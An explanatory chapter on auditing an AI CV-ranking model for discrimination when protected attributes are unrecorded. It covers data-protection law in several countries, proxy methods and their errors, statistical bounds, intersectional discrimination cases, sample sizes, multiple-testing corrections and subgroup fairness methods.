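In 2007 the French parliament voted to let researchers process data on ethnic origin in studies of discrimination. The Constitutional Council struck the provision down. It held that such studies may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. French researchers therefore usually work with the birthplace and nationality of people and their parents. The 2025 census added an optional question about where respondents' parents were born.

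Data on parents' birthplace does not identify the grandchildren of immigrants, or many Black French people whose families come from Martinique or Guadeloupe, since both are part of France. Article 4a does not address the French ruling, so a cautious employer in France would avoid asking applicants about their ethnicity.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity, which covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation and isn't limited to AI. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that Britain has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, so discrimination law is no obstacle either. South Africa's data protection law restricts information on race but makes an exception for measures that protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. The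 employer that ranks CVs in New York City, France, India and South Africa could therefore record race much more easily in South Africa than in France.

In the United States, the rules on collecting data about protected characteristics depend on the kind of decision being made. An employer may ask an applicant whether she can lift heavy boxes, but generally may not ask whether she has a disability until it has offered her the job. But it may invite applicants to disclose a disability voluntarily for some affirmative action programmes.

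Lenders generally may not ask about a borrower's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, so they have to ensure fairness without that information, as Wang and colleagues note. Mortgages are the main exception, because lenders have to collect and report race and sex. A lender may also ask as part of a formal test of its own practices. Researchers can therefore compare approval rates by race for home loans, but usually have to estimate them for car loans.

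### Asking applicants or using existing records

The table sets out the main ways to study a protected ground that the employer's own records lack.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Answers on a form separate from the CV | The attribute for everyone who answers | People who decline may fare differently |
| Trusted third party | The employer's decisions, and attributes that only the third party sees | Rates for each group | Leaks, very small groups, bans on sharing |
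| Linked survey | Applicants' records, and a survey that asked about the attribute | Rates for people who appear in both | Uneven matching and outdated answers |
| Proxy | Surname, address or similar clues | A guess or probability for each person | Wrong guesses hide, shrink or invent gaps |
| Statistical bounds | Two tables with a variable in common | A range for the gap | The range may be too wide to be useful |

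Self-report is the most direct method, but many people won't answer. Wang and colleagues mention that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Suppose 500 disabled people apply for jobs and 200 disclose their disability. The model selects 40% of those 200, the same rate as for applicants without disabilities, but only 20% of the other 300, many of whom have gaps in their CVs because of long illnesses. The true selection rate for disabled applicants is 28%, but the data from the forms show no difference between the groups. The researcher should at least compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't.

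Some people are more willing to answer if the employer never sees their answers. A trusted third party can hold the attributes, receive the employer's decisions and return only the rate for each group. Airbnb set up a similar arrangement in 2020, in which an outside partner judged guests' apparent race from photographs and first names and kept those judgments apart from the company's records. Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as white. In the EU, the rule against other parties accessing special category data may prohibit such an arrangement.

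Group totals can also reveal facts about individuals. If an employer requests the number of gay applicants, removes one person from the file and requests it again, a drop in the total shows that the person is gay. The third party therefore has to refuse requests about very small groups and requests that differ from earlier ones by only a few people.

A statistical office may already have recorded the attribute in a survey or census. It can link the employer's file to its own records and release a table without names. The link often relies on names, birth dates and addresses, so it fails more often for people who have recently moved or changed their surname, as many women do at marriage. If those people also fare worse in the selection, the linked table will understate the gap.

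### Guessing from surnames and addresses

American regulators and lenders have long estimated race from a person's surname and address. For each racial group, the usual method multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in that neighbourhood. In the 2010 census, about 48% of people called Williams were Black and 46% were white. If Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in a particular neighbourhood, the odds that a Williams there is Black rather than white are 192 to 46, a probability of about 81%. The method assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

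In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used such estimates in a case about car loans, and the lender, Ally, agreed to pay $98 million. By contrast, under New York City's guidance on its hiring audits, auditors may not infer applicants' race or sex.

A guess that is right 80% of the time can distort the results more than it might seem. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the model selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The proxy puts 80% of each group in the right place. Of the people it labels A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, and the other label is the mirror image. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the researcher will see:

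- Labelled A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
- Labelled B: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12, and the ratio of the two rates has risen from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the American four-fifths threshold. If the proxy were right 75% of the time, the rates would be 55% and 45%, and the model would pass.

A researcher can correct for this if she knows how accurate the proxy is among these applicants, which usually means asking a sample of them which group they belong to. When the groups are the same size, the visible gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the shares of right and wrong guesses, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing the visible gap of 12 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20.

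Proxy errors hide more of the gap when a group is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B, and the selection rates and the proxy's accuracy are the same as before. The proxy labels 80 members of B correctly, but it also labels 180 members of A as B, so 69% of the people labelled B are actually in A. The measured selection rate is 54% for people labelled B and 59% for people labelled A, so a true gap of 20 points appears to be less than six.

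Proxy errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the model selects 50 of the 100 people in each group for interviews. The proxy misclassifies 20 members of B as A because they live in rich areas, and all 20 are selected. It also misclassifies 20 members of A as B because they live in poor areas, and none of them are selected. The researcher would report selection rates of 70% for A and 30% for B.

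That example is extreme, but errors of this kind do occur. In a 2024 study, the political scientists Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber tested the surname-and-address method on American voters and found that it most often mistook people from minorities for white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. Employers often prefer the same people, so a researcher testing a hiring model should not assume that the errors are unrelated to selection.

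Sometimes an attribute that could serve as a proxy is worth studying for its own sake. Wang and colleagues mention *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software. It grouped faces by skin type because racial labels are unstable. Similarly, a researcher in France who compares applicants from different suburbs is directly measuring place of residence, which is a protected ground there. She would need a proxy only if she also drew conclusions about ethnic origin.

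### Calculating a range instead of guessing

A researcher may be able to show that a gap exists without guessing anyone's group. Suppose 100 people apply from the north of a town and 100 from the south, and the model selects 30 from the north and 60 from the south. Other records show that 90 of the northern applicants and 10 of the southern ones belong to a minority, but not which applicants these are.

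Only 10 majority applicants live in the north, so at least 20 of the 30 people selected from there must belong to the minority, and all 30 might. Of those selected from the south, between 0 and 10 might belong to the minority. The model has therefore selected between 20 and 40 of the 100 minority applicants, and between 50 and 70 of the 100 majority applicants. Even in the case most favourable to the employer, the selection rate is 10 percentage points lower for the minority (40%) than for the majority (50%).

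The method works here because the two areas are so segregated. If the minority made up 60% of applicants in the north and 40% in the south, its selection rate could be anything from 0% to 70%. Using census figures is also risky, since the people who apply for a job may differ from the people who live nearby.

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census table gives ethnicity by occupation. The researchers generate many three-way tables of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, run the bank's model on each, and report the lowest, highest and average gap between ethnic groups.

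In 25,000 simulated cases where the true value was known, the range always contained it. The average was less reliable. For the difference between two groups' approval rates, its errors averaged close to zero (−0.002) but had a spread of 0.151, or about 15 percentage points. For the ratio of the rates, the spread was 0.41, which is far too large for a test against a threshold of 0.8. The simulations drew their populations at random, and real ones may be less balanced. Each case had only three variables with two values each, because computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

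A quicker approach produces a single figure by assuming that people in the same occupation have similar savings whatever their ethnicity. That assumption can remove the difference the researcher is looking for. If minority clerks have less saved than other clerks, and the model scores people with more savings higher, the estimate of the disparity will be too low. A wide range is less satisfying, but it shows the uncertainty that the single figure hides.

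### When the guess is itself a harm

If a lender guesses a borrower's race only for use in a statistical test, a wrong guess will probably never affect the borrower. Guessing sexual orientation is more dangerous, because a Kenyan applicant labelled as gay may get into trouble with the police whether or not the label is right. When few people have a characteristic, most of those labelled as having it may well not have it.

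Guessing also takes away a person's choice about what to reveal. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, many families gave up caste surnames during the twentieth century, and people often use an initial instead. An employer that guessed applicants' caste from their villages and schools would restore a label their families had deliberately dropped. A guess about religion may also rely on a stereotype, such as the assumption that everyone with an Arabic name is Muslim, which is wrong for many Arab Christians.

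Guessing people's protected characteristics also raises a legal objection under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that methods for making AI fairer can interfere with that principle. Storing guesses about people's religions is an obvious example.

A researcher can reduce the danger by working with probabilities rather than labels. If ten applicants each have a 30% chance of belonging to a group, she can count three expected members, keep only the totals and delete the individual probabilities. But someone could still repeat the calculation from the same names and addresses. She should therefore avoid inferring real people's religion, sexual orientation or caste wherever exposure could threaten their safety or livelihood. Fictional CVs or a voluntary survey are better, even if they answer a narrower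 question. In other cases, she should ask organisations that represent the group whether they want the test before she runs it.

### Reporting what nobody measured

Researchers will be unable to measure some relevant attributes. If a report leaves these out, readers can't tell whether anyone considered them. The results table should therefore list every attribute the researcher judged relevant, including those she could not measure. For each unmeasured attribute, she should state why it matters, what prevented measurement, what she tried instead and how large the error of that method might be, and which kind of discrimination she may have missed.

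For the French part of the employer's test, some of the entries could look like this:

| Attribute | Measured? | What the employer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes, from the application form | Selection rates for women and men |
| Disability | Partly, because 30% of applicants answered | Rates for those who answered, and the selection rate of those who did not |
| Ethnic origin | No, because of French limits on ethnic statistics | Results from fictional CVs with different surnames; the effect of school preferences on real applicants is unknown |
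| Religion | No, because the employer decided not to ask or guess | Results from fictional CVs that mention religious charities; subtler clues remain untested |

The employer can then report that it found no gap between women and men, but it cannot claim that its model is free of bias. If the law changes or more applicants agree to answer, the next researcher can see from the table where to start.

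## Combined grounds, small groups and many tests

An employer that tests its hiring model separately for sex and for race can miss discrimination against Black women. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 white men apply, and the model selects 30 of the Black women and 50 from each other group.

| Groups compared | Selection rates | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|
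| Women; men | 40%; 50% | 0.80 |
| Black applicants; white applicants | 40%; 50% | 0.80 |
| Black women; everyone else | 30%; 50% | 0.60 |

The first two ratios just pass the American four-fifths rule, but the third clearly fails. Black women are an *intersectional group* because two attributes together define them. Grazioso and colleagues explain that Michael Kearns and others call this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to rig the result. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, point out that a model that treats every combined group alike must also treat women and men alike, and all racial groups alike.

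Some courts reject claims based on combined grounds, and combined groups quickly become too small to measure. Testing every combination would otherwise seem the safest course.

### Black women in American courts

Before 1970, General Motors employed only one Black woman at its St. Louis plant, as a janitor. By late 1973 it employed 155 Black women there among about 8,500 workers. In January 1974 the company cut jobs, starting with the people it had hired most recently, and laid off every Black woman in production. Emma DeGraffenreid and four others sued.

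In 1976 a district court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. It held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but that combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that legislators had not intended. The sex claim on its own failed partly because the plant had employed women for years, including some who made car seats in a department with no Black women. On appeal, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld the seniority system because of two new Supreme Court decisions.

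Three years later, another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took the opposite view. It held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had repeatedly applied for promotion at an anti-poverty agency in Texas. The trial judge found no race discrimination because one post she wanted went to a Black man, and her claim of sex discrimination was weakened because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts. The appeals judges noted that the Civil Rights Act joins its grounds with "or", and that the House of Representatives had refused to add "solely" before "sex". They told the trial court to treat Black men and white women as outside Jefferies's group.

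The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in 1989 for the way such disadvantages interact. American courts now widely accept combined claims, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1137 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2024) cites research in which people making them won 15% of their cases, compared with 31% for other claimants. People with weak cases may list more grounds, so the gap does not prove that judges treat combined claims unfairly. California's governor signed SB 1137, which changed the state's law to cover combinations explicitly, in September 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

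Combining age with sex is harder in the United States because the two grounds are in different statutes. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), the Tenth Circuit revived a disparate impact claim under the statute that covers sex, brought by older women who had lost their jobs at a casino company. The Tenth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to accept such a claim, according to *Tenth Circuit Ruled in Favor of Sex-Plus-Age Claims of Discrimination* (2021). Its decision does not bind the federal courts in New York.

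### Combined grounds in other countries

David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, had lived with his male partner for more than 30 years. The college's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if the two had married or entered a civil partnership before Parris turned 60. He turned 60 in 2006, but Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, so he could not meet the condition. A heterosexual colleague of his age could have met it, and so could a younger gay colleague.

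In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination, because EU law let Ireland decide when to recognise same-sex partnerships and allowed pension schemes to set age limits. The law firm Thompsons quotes the court's conclusion that combining two grounds creates "no new category of discrimination" if neither ground establishes discrimination alone. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2016) called the judgment another failed opportunity. A defender of the court could reply that a combined claim would have let Parris get around an exception that legislators deliberately made for pensions. That argument doesn't apply to the Black women in the opening example, because no exception permits the model's treatment of them.

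The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 departs from *Parris* by defining pay discrimination to include discrimination based on sex combined with any ground in the race and employment directives. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law. The definition covers pay, not hiring, and would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age with sexual orientation. Under the directive, this definition does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground except sex, so few will have the figures to check for combined discrimination.

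Ten member states explicitly ban *multiple* discrimination, which covers any case with more than one ground. Chopin and Germaine found that only Spain (since 2022) and Belgium (since 2023) explicitly ban *intersectional* discrimination, where the grounds work together. They report very few cases, and courts rarely award more compensation when there are several grounds. In a 2010 Swedish case, an employer discriminated against an older woman based on sex when it didn't interview her and based on age when it didn't hire her, but the court did not increase her award.

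Section 14 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* would let someone claim direct discrimination because of two characteristics together, but no government had brought it into force by April 2026. Edwin Coe's *Dual discrimination* reported that Labour planned to do so if it won power. The section would not cover indirect discrimination, so older women whom a model rejected for their career breaks would have to rely on sex or age separately.

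Canada's rule is clearer. Under section 3.1 of the federal human rights act, as reproduced by HR Insider, a Canadian website for personnel managers, discrimination includes "the effect of a combination of prohibited grounds". The word "effect" matters for models because a claimant need not show that anyone meant to single out Black women or older women.

South Africa's constitution bans unfair discrimination on "one or more grounds". In 2020 the country's Constitutional Court ruled on the case of Maria Mahlangu, a domestic worker who had drowned in her employer's pool. Her daughter got no compensation because the law on workplace injuries excluded domestic workers. The court found that this exclusion was unfair discrimination, reasoning that most domestic workers were Black women and that it harmed them through race, sex and class together. India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate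 "on grounds only of" the characteristics it lists. Judges once read "only" as excluding cases where sex combined with something else, but a Supreme Court judge rejected that reading in 2018.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the employer that ranks CVs in New York City, France, India and South Africa receives 10,000 applications in each place. Seven attributes with two values each, such as disabled and not disabled, divide each place's applicants into 2⁷ = 128 groups. If the applicants were spread evenly, each group would have about 78 people. Including groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as disabled women, brings the total to 2,186.

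Whether a group is large enough depends on the gap the researcher wants to detect. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that is only chance, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of people she needs in the smaller group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the smaller group's selection rate, p₂ is the larger group's, and k is the larger group's size divided by the smaller group's. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. For rates of 40% and 50%, two groups of equal size need about 385 people each. If the larger group is far larger, the term with k is close to zero, and the smaller group needs 7.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, or about 190 people.

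A group that makes up 2% of the 10,000 applicants has 200 members, so it is just large enough. If half of them are women, those 100 women are too few, because the researcher would have only about a 53% chance of detecting the same gap. If the model selected 40 of the women, the data would be compatible with an underlying selection rate anywhere between about 30% and 50%.

Low selection rates make the problem worse. A model that shortlists 8% of one group and 10% of another has the same ratio of 0.8, but detecting the gap would require more than 1,400 people in the smaller group. Measures that consider only qualified applicants also leave fewer people in every group.

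New York City lets auditors leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. With 10,000 applicants, the limit is 200 people, which is close to what the formula requires. With 1,000, auditors would have to include a category of 20 people, which is much too small for a reliable ratio.

### Twelve tests and their false alarms

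Testing more attributes also produces more false alarms. If a model is fair and the employer runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one is 46%. Testing all 128 groups would produce about six false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 12 tests must meet a limit of 0.42%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, but a small group now needs about 330 people instead of about 190, so the group of 200 is no longer large enough.

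The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict. It is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the gaps it flags, on average. Suppose the four lowest of the 12 results have p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that wide if the model treated both groups alike.) The method compares the lowest with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on, and flags the first three gaps. Bonferroni flags only the first, and a researcher who made no correction would report all four.

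The less strict method makes more sense for an employer's internal checks, because a false alarm only leads to a second test, while a missed gap may keep people out of jobs. Before telling a court or the public that the model discriminates, the researcher should check each flagged gap on new applicants or fictional CVs. She should also report the size of the gap, since with 40,000 fictional CVs in each group, even a gap of one percentage point will usually be statistically significant.

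### Ranking attributes before the test

A researcher can avoid some of this loss by choosing a few main comparisons in advance. With four main comparisons instead of 12, the Bonferroni limit is 1.25% and a small group needs about 270 people. She can still publish the other results as leads for later studies.

The number of tests depends on the number of comparisons, not the number of attributes. Comparing the best-performing of seven racial categories with each of the others takes six tests. Testing whether the seven rates differ at all counts as one test, but it doesn't identify which group does badly.

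Ranking attributes by how easy they are to measure will put race and sex first again. Evidence of local discrimination is a better guide, and it can point to combinations that researchers might not think to test. The WORLD Policy Analysis Center describes a study of French financial firms in which 25-year-old women were far less likely than equally qualified men of the same age to get an interview for a long-term contract, while 37-year-old women faced no such disadvantage. Employers may have expected the younger women to have children soon. A test that combined women of all ages could have missed the younger women's disadvantage.

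The center also describes an American experiment with CVs whose hobbies suggested a rich or a modest background. Employers invited 16% of the richer men and 4% of the richer women to interview, compared with 1% of the poorer men and 6% of the poorer women. Signs of wealth seemed to help men but not women. The sociologists who ran the experiment, Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik, sent 316 applications, so the richer women received only three invitations and the poorer women five. The evidence that richer men had an advantage over everyone else is much stronger.

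### Borrowing information from other groups

When a group is too small to judge alone, a statistical model can combine its results with those of other groups. Suppose the hiring model selects 40% of all applicants but 4 of 20 disabled women over 50, a raw rate of 20%. A pooled estimate might add 40 hypothetical applicants to the group, 16 of them selected to match the overall rate, which gives (4 + 16) ÷ 60, or 33%. For a group of 400 with the same raw rate, the estimate would be 22%, because the larger group has more data of its own. The researcher sets the weight of the overall rate according to how much rates vary between groups.

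Pooling keeps a few chance rejections from looking like discrimination, but it can also hide real discrimination. A statistical model that only adds an effect of race to an effect of sex cannot represent a penalty that applies only to Black women. A researcher who used one would repeat the district court's mistake in *DeGraffenreid*. The researcher should let the two attributes interact and publish the raw count next to the pooled estimate.

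### Searching for badly treated groups

A researcher can let an algorithm look for groups instead of listing them. In the *subgroup fairness* method of Kearns and colleagues, one algorithm looks for the group with the worst gap among all those the protected attributes can define, and another retrains the model to reduce that gap. The two alternate until no large gap remains.

The method weights each gap by the group's share of the population, because rates in tiny groups are unreliable. As a result, it can allow large gaps for small groups. If the limit is 0.005, the rate for a group that makes up half of all applicants can differ from the overall rate by at most 1 percentage point (0.5 × 0.01), while the rate for a group that makes up 2% can be 25 points below it (0.02 × 0.25). An employer that uses this method should check important small groups separately.

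In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration*, a method for making scores accurate within many groups. Suppose a score of 30% means an applicant has a 30% chance of doing well in the job. The method checks whether about 30% of the older women with that score do well, and does the same for many other groups and scores. If 45% of them do well, it raises their scores and repeats the checks. This corrects scores that underrate a group, but it does not equalise selection rates. The corrected scores also depend on how the employer measures success. If managers have always rated older women too harshly, the scores will reproduce those ratings.

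Recent results suggest that multicalibration methods are practical but not always necessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen and colleagues found that models whose scores were already accurate overall tended to be fairly accurate for subgroups too. Researchers at Meta reported in *MCGrad* (2025) that the company used their method in hundreds of its models and that the method did not require anyone to specify the groups.

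Lee and colleagues instead add a penalty during training when predictions depend on any combination of protected attributes. The penalty works with age in years as well as with categories. On COMPAS, training for equality only between white and non-white defendants left gaps between women and men and among the non-white groups. Their method made average predictions similar for every combination of sex and ethnicity, with some loss of accuracy. Some of these groups are tiny, so the averages may not be similar for new defendants.

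All these searches need data on the attributes. A search through thousands of groups will also find some gaps by chance, so the researcher should search half of the applicants and test any gaps she finds on the other half.

### The completed table for the CV example

The employer can now decide what to test in each place. Its model takes only text as input, so the table leaves out physical appearance. The group sizes are invented and assume 10,000 applicants in each place. A "main test" is one of at most four comparisons per place that the employer chooses in advance and runs on real applicants.

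| Attribute and place | Legal basis | Local importance | Available data | Group size | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, all four | Listed everywhere | High; career breaks lower women's scores | Application form | 4,000 women | Main test |
| Age, all four | Listed except in India | High | Application form | 1,500 aged 50 or over | Main test; secondary in South Africa |
| Race, New York City | Listed | High | Voluntary form | 2,000 Black applicants | Main test |
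| Race and sex, New York City | Combined claims possible; city audit covers both | High | Voluntary form | 1,000 Black women | Main test |
| Women under 30, France | Both grounds listed, no explicit rule on combinations | High, from the study of financial firms | Application form | 1,000 | Main test |
| Place of residence, France | Listed | High for poor suburbs | Address on CV | 600 from the poorest suburbs | Main test |
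| Race, South Africa | Listed | High | Form for official staff reports | 7,000 African applicants | Main test |
| Race and sex, South Africa | "One or more grounds" | High | Same form | 3,000 African women | Main test |
| Language, South Africa | Listed | High | Question about first language | 2,000 isiZulu speakers | Main test |
| Disability, all four | Listed, but unclear in India | High | Voluntary answers | 200 | Publish the rate and its range; add fictional CVs |
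| Disabled women, all four | As for disability and sex | High | Voluntary answers | 100 | Publish raw and pooled rates; combine several years |
| Ethnic origin and surname, France | Listed | High | Names only | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
| Caste, India | Only the ban on untouchability | High | None that is safe to use | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
| Religion, all four | Listed except in India | High, especially in India | Not collected | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
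| Sexual orientation, all four | Listed except in India | High | Not collected | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
| Being transgender, all four | Protected everywhere | High | Few people disclose it | 30 | Fictional CVs |
| HIV status, all four | Protected everywhere | Highest in South Africa | Not collected | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
| Family situation, all four | Listed except in India | High for mothers | Career breaks give hints | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
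| Criminal record, New York City | Listed | High | City law bars asking before a job offer | Unknown | Fictional CVs |
| Family wealth, New York City | None | High, from the CV experiment | Schools and hobbies give hints | Unknown | Fictional CVs |

Some entries may soon need updating. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger American employers count their staff by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports don't cover applicants. New York City's audit would still need applicants' race and sex, so the employer should keep its voluntary form.

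The group of 100 disabled women may become large enough over time. If a similar number apply next year and the employer has not changed the model, it can combine the two years' applicants to get about 200.
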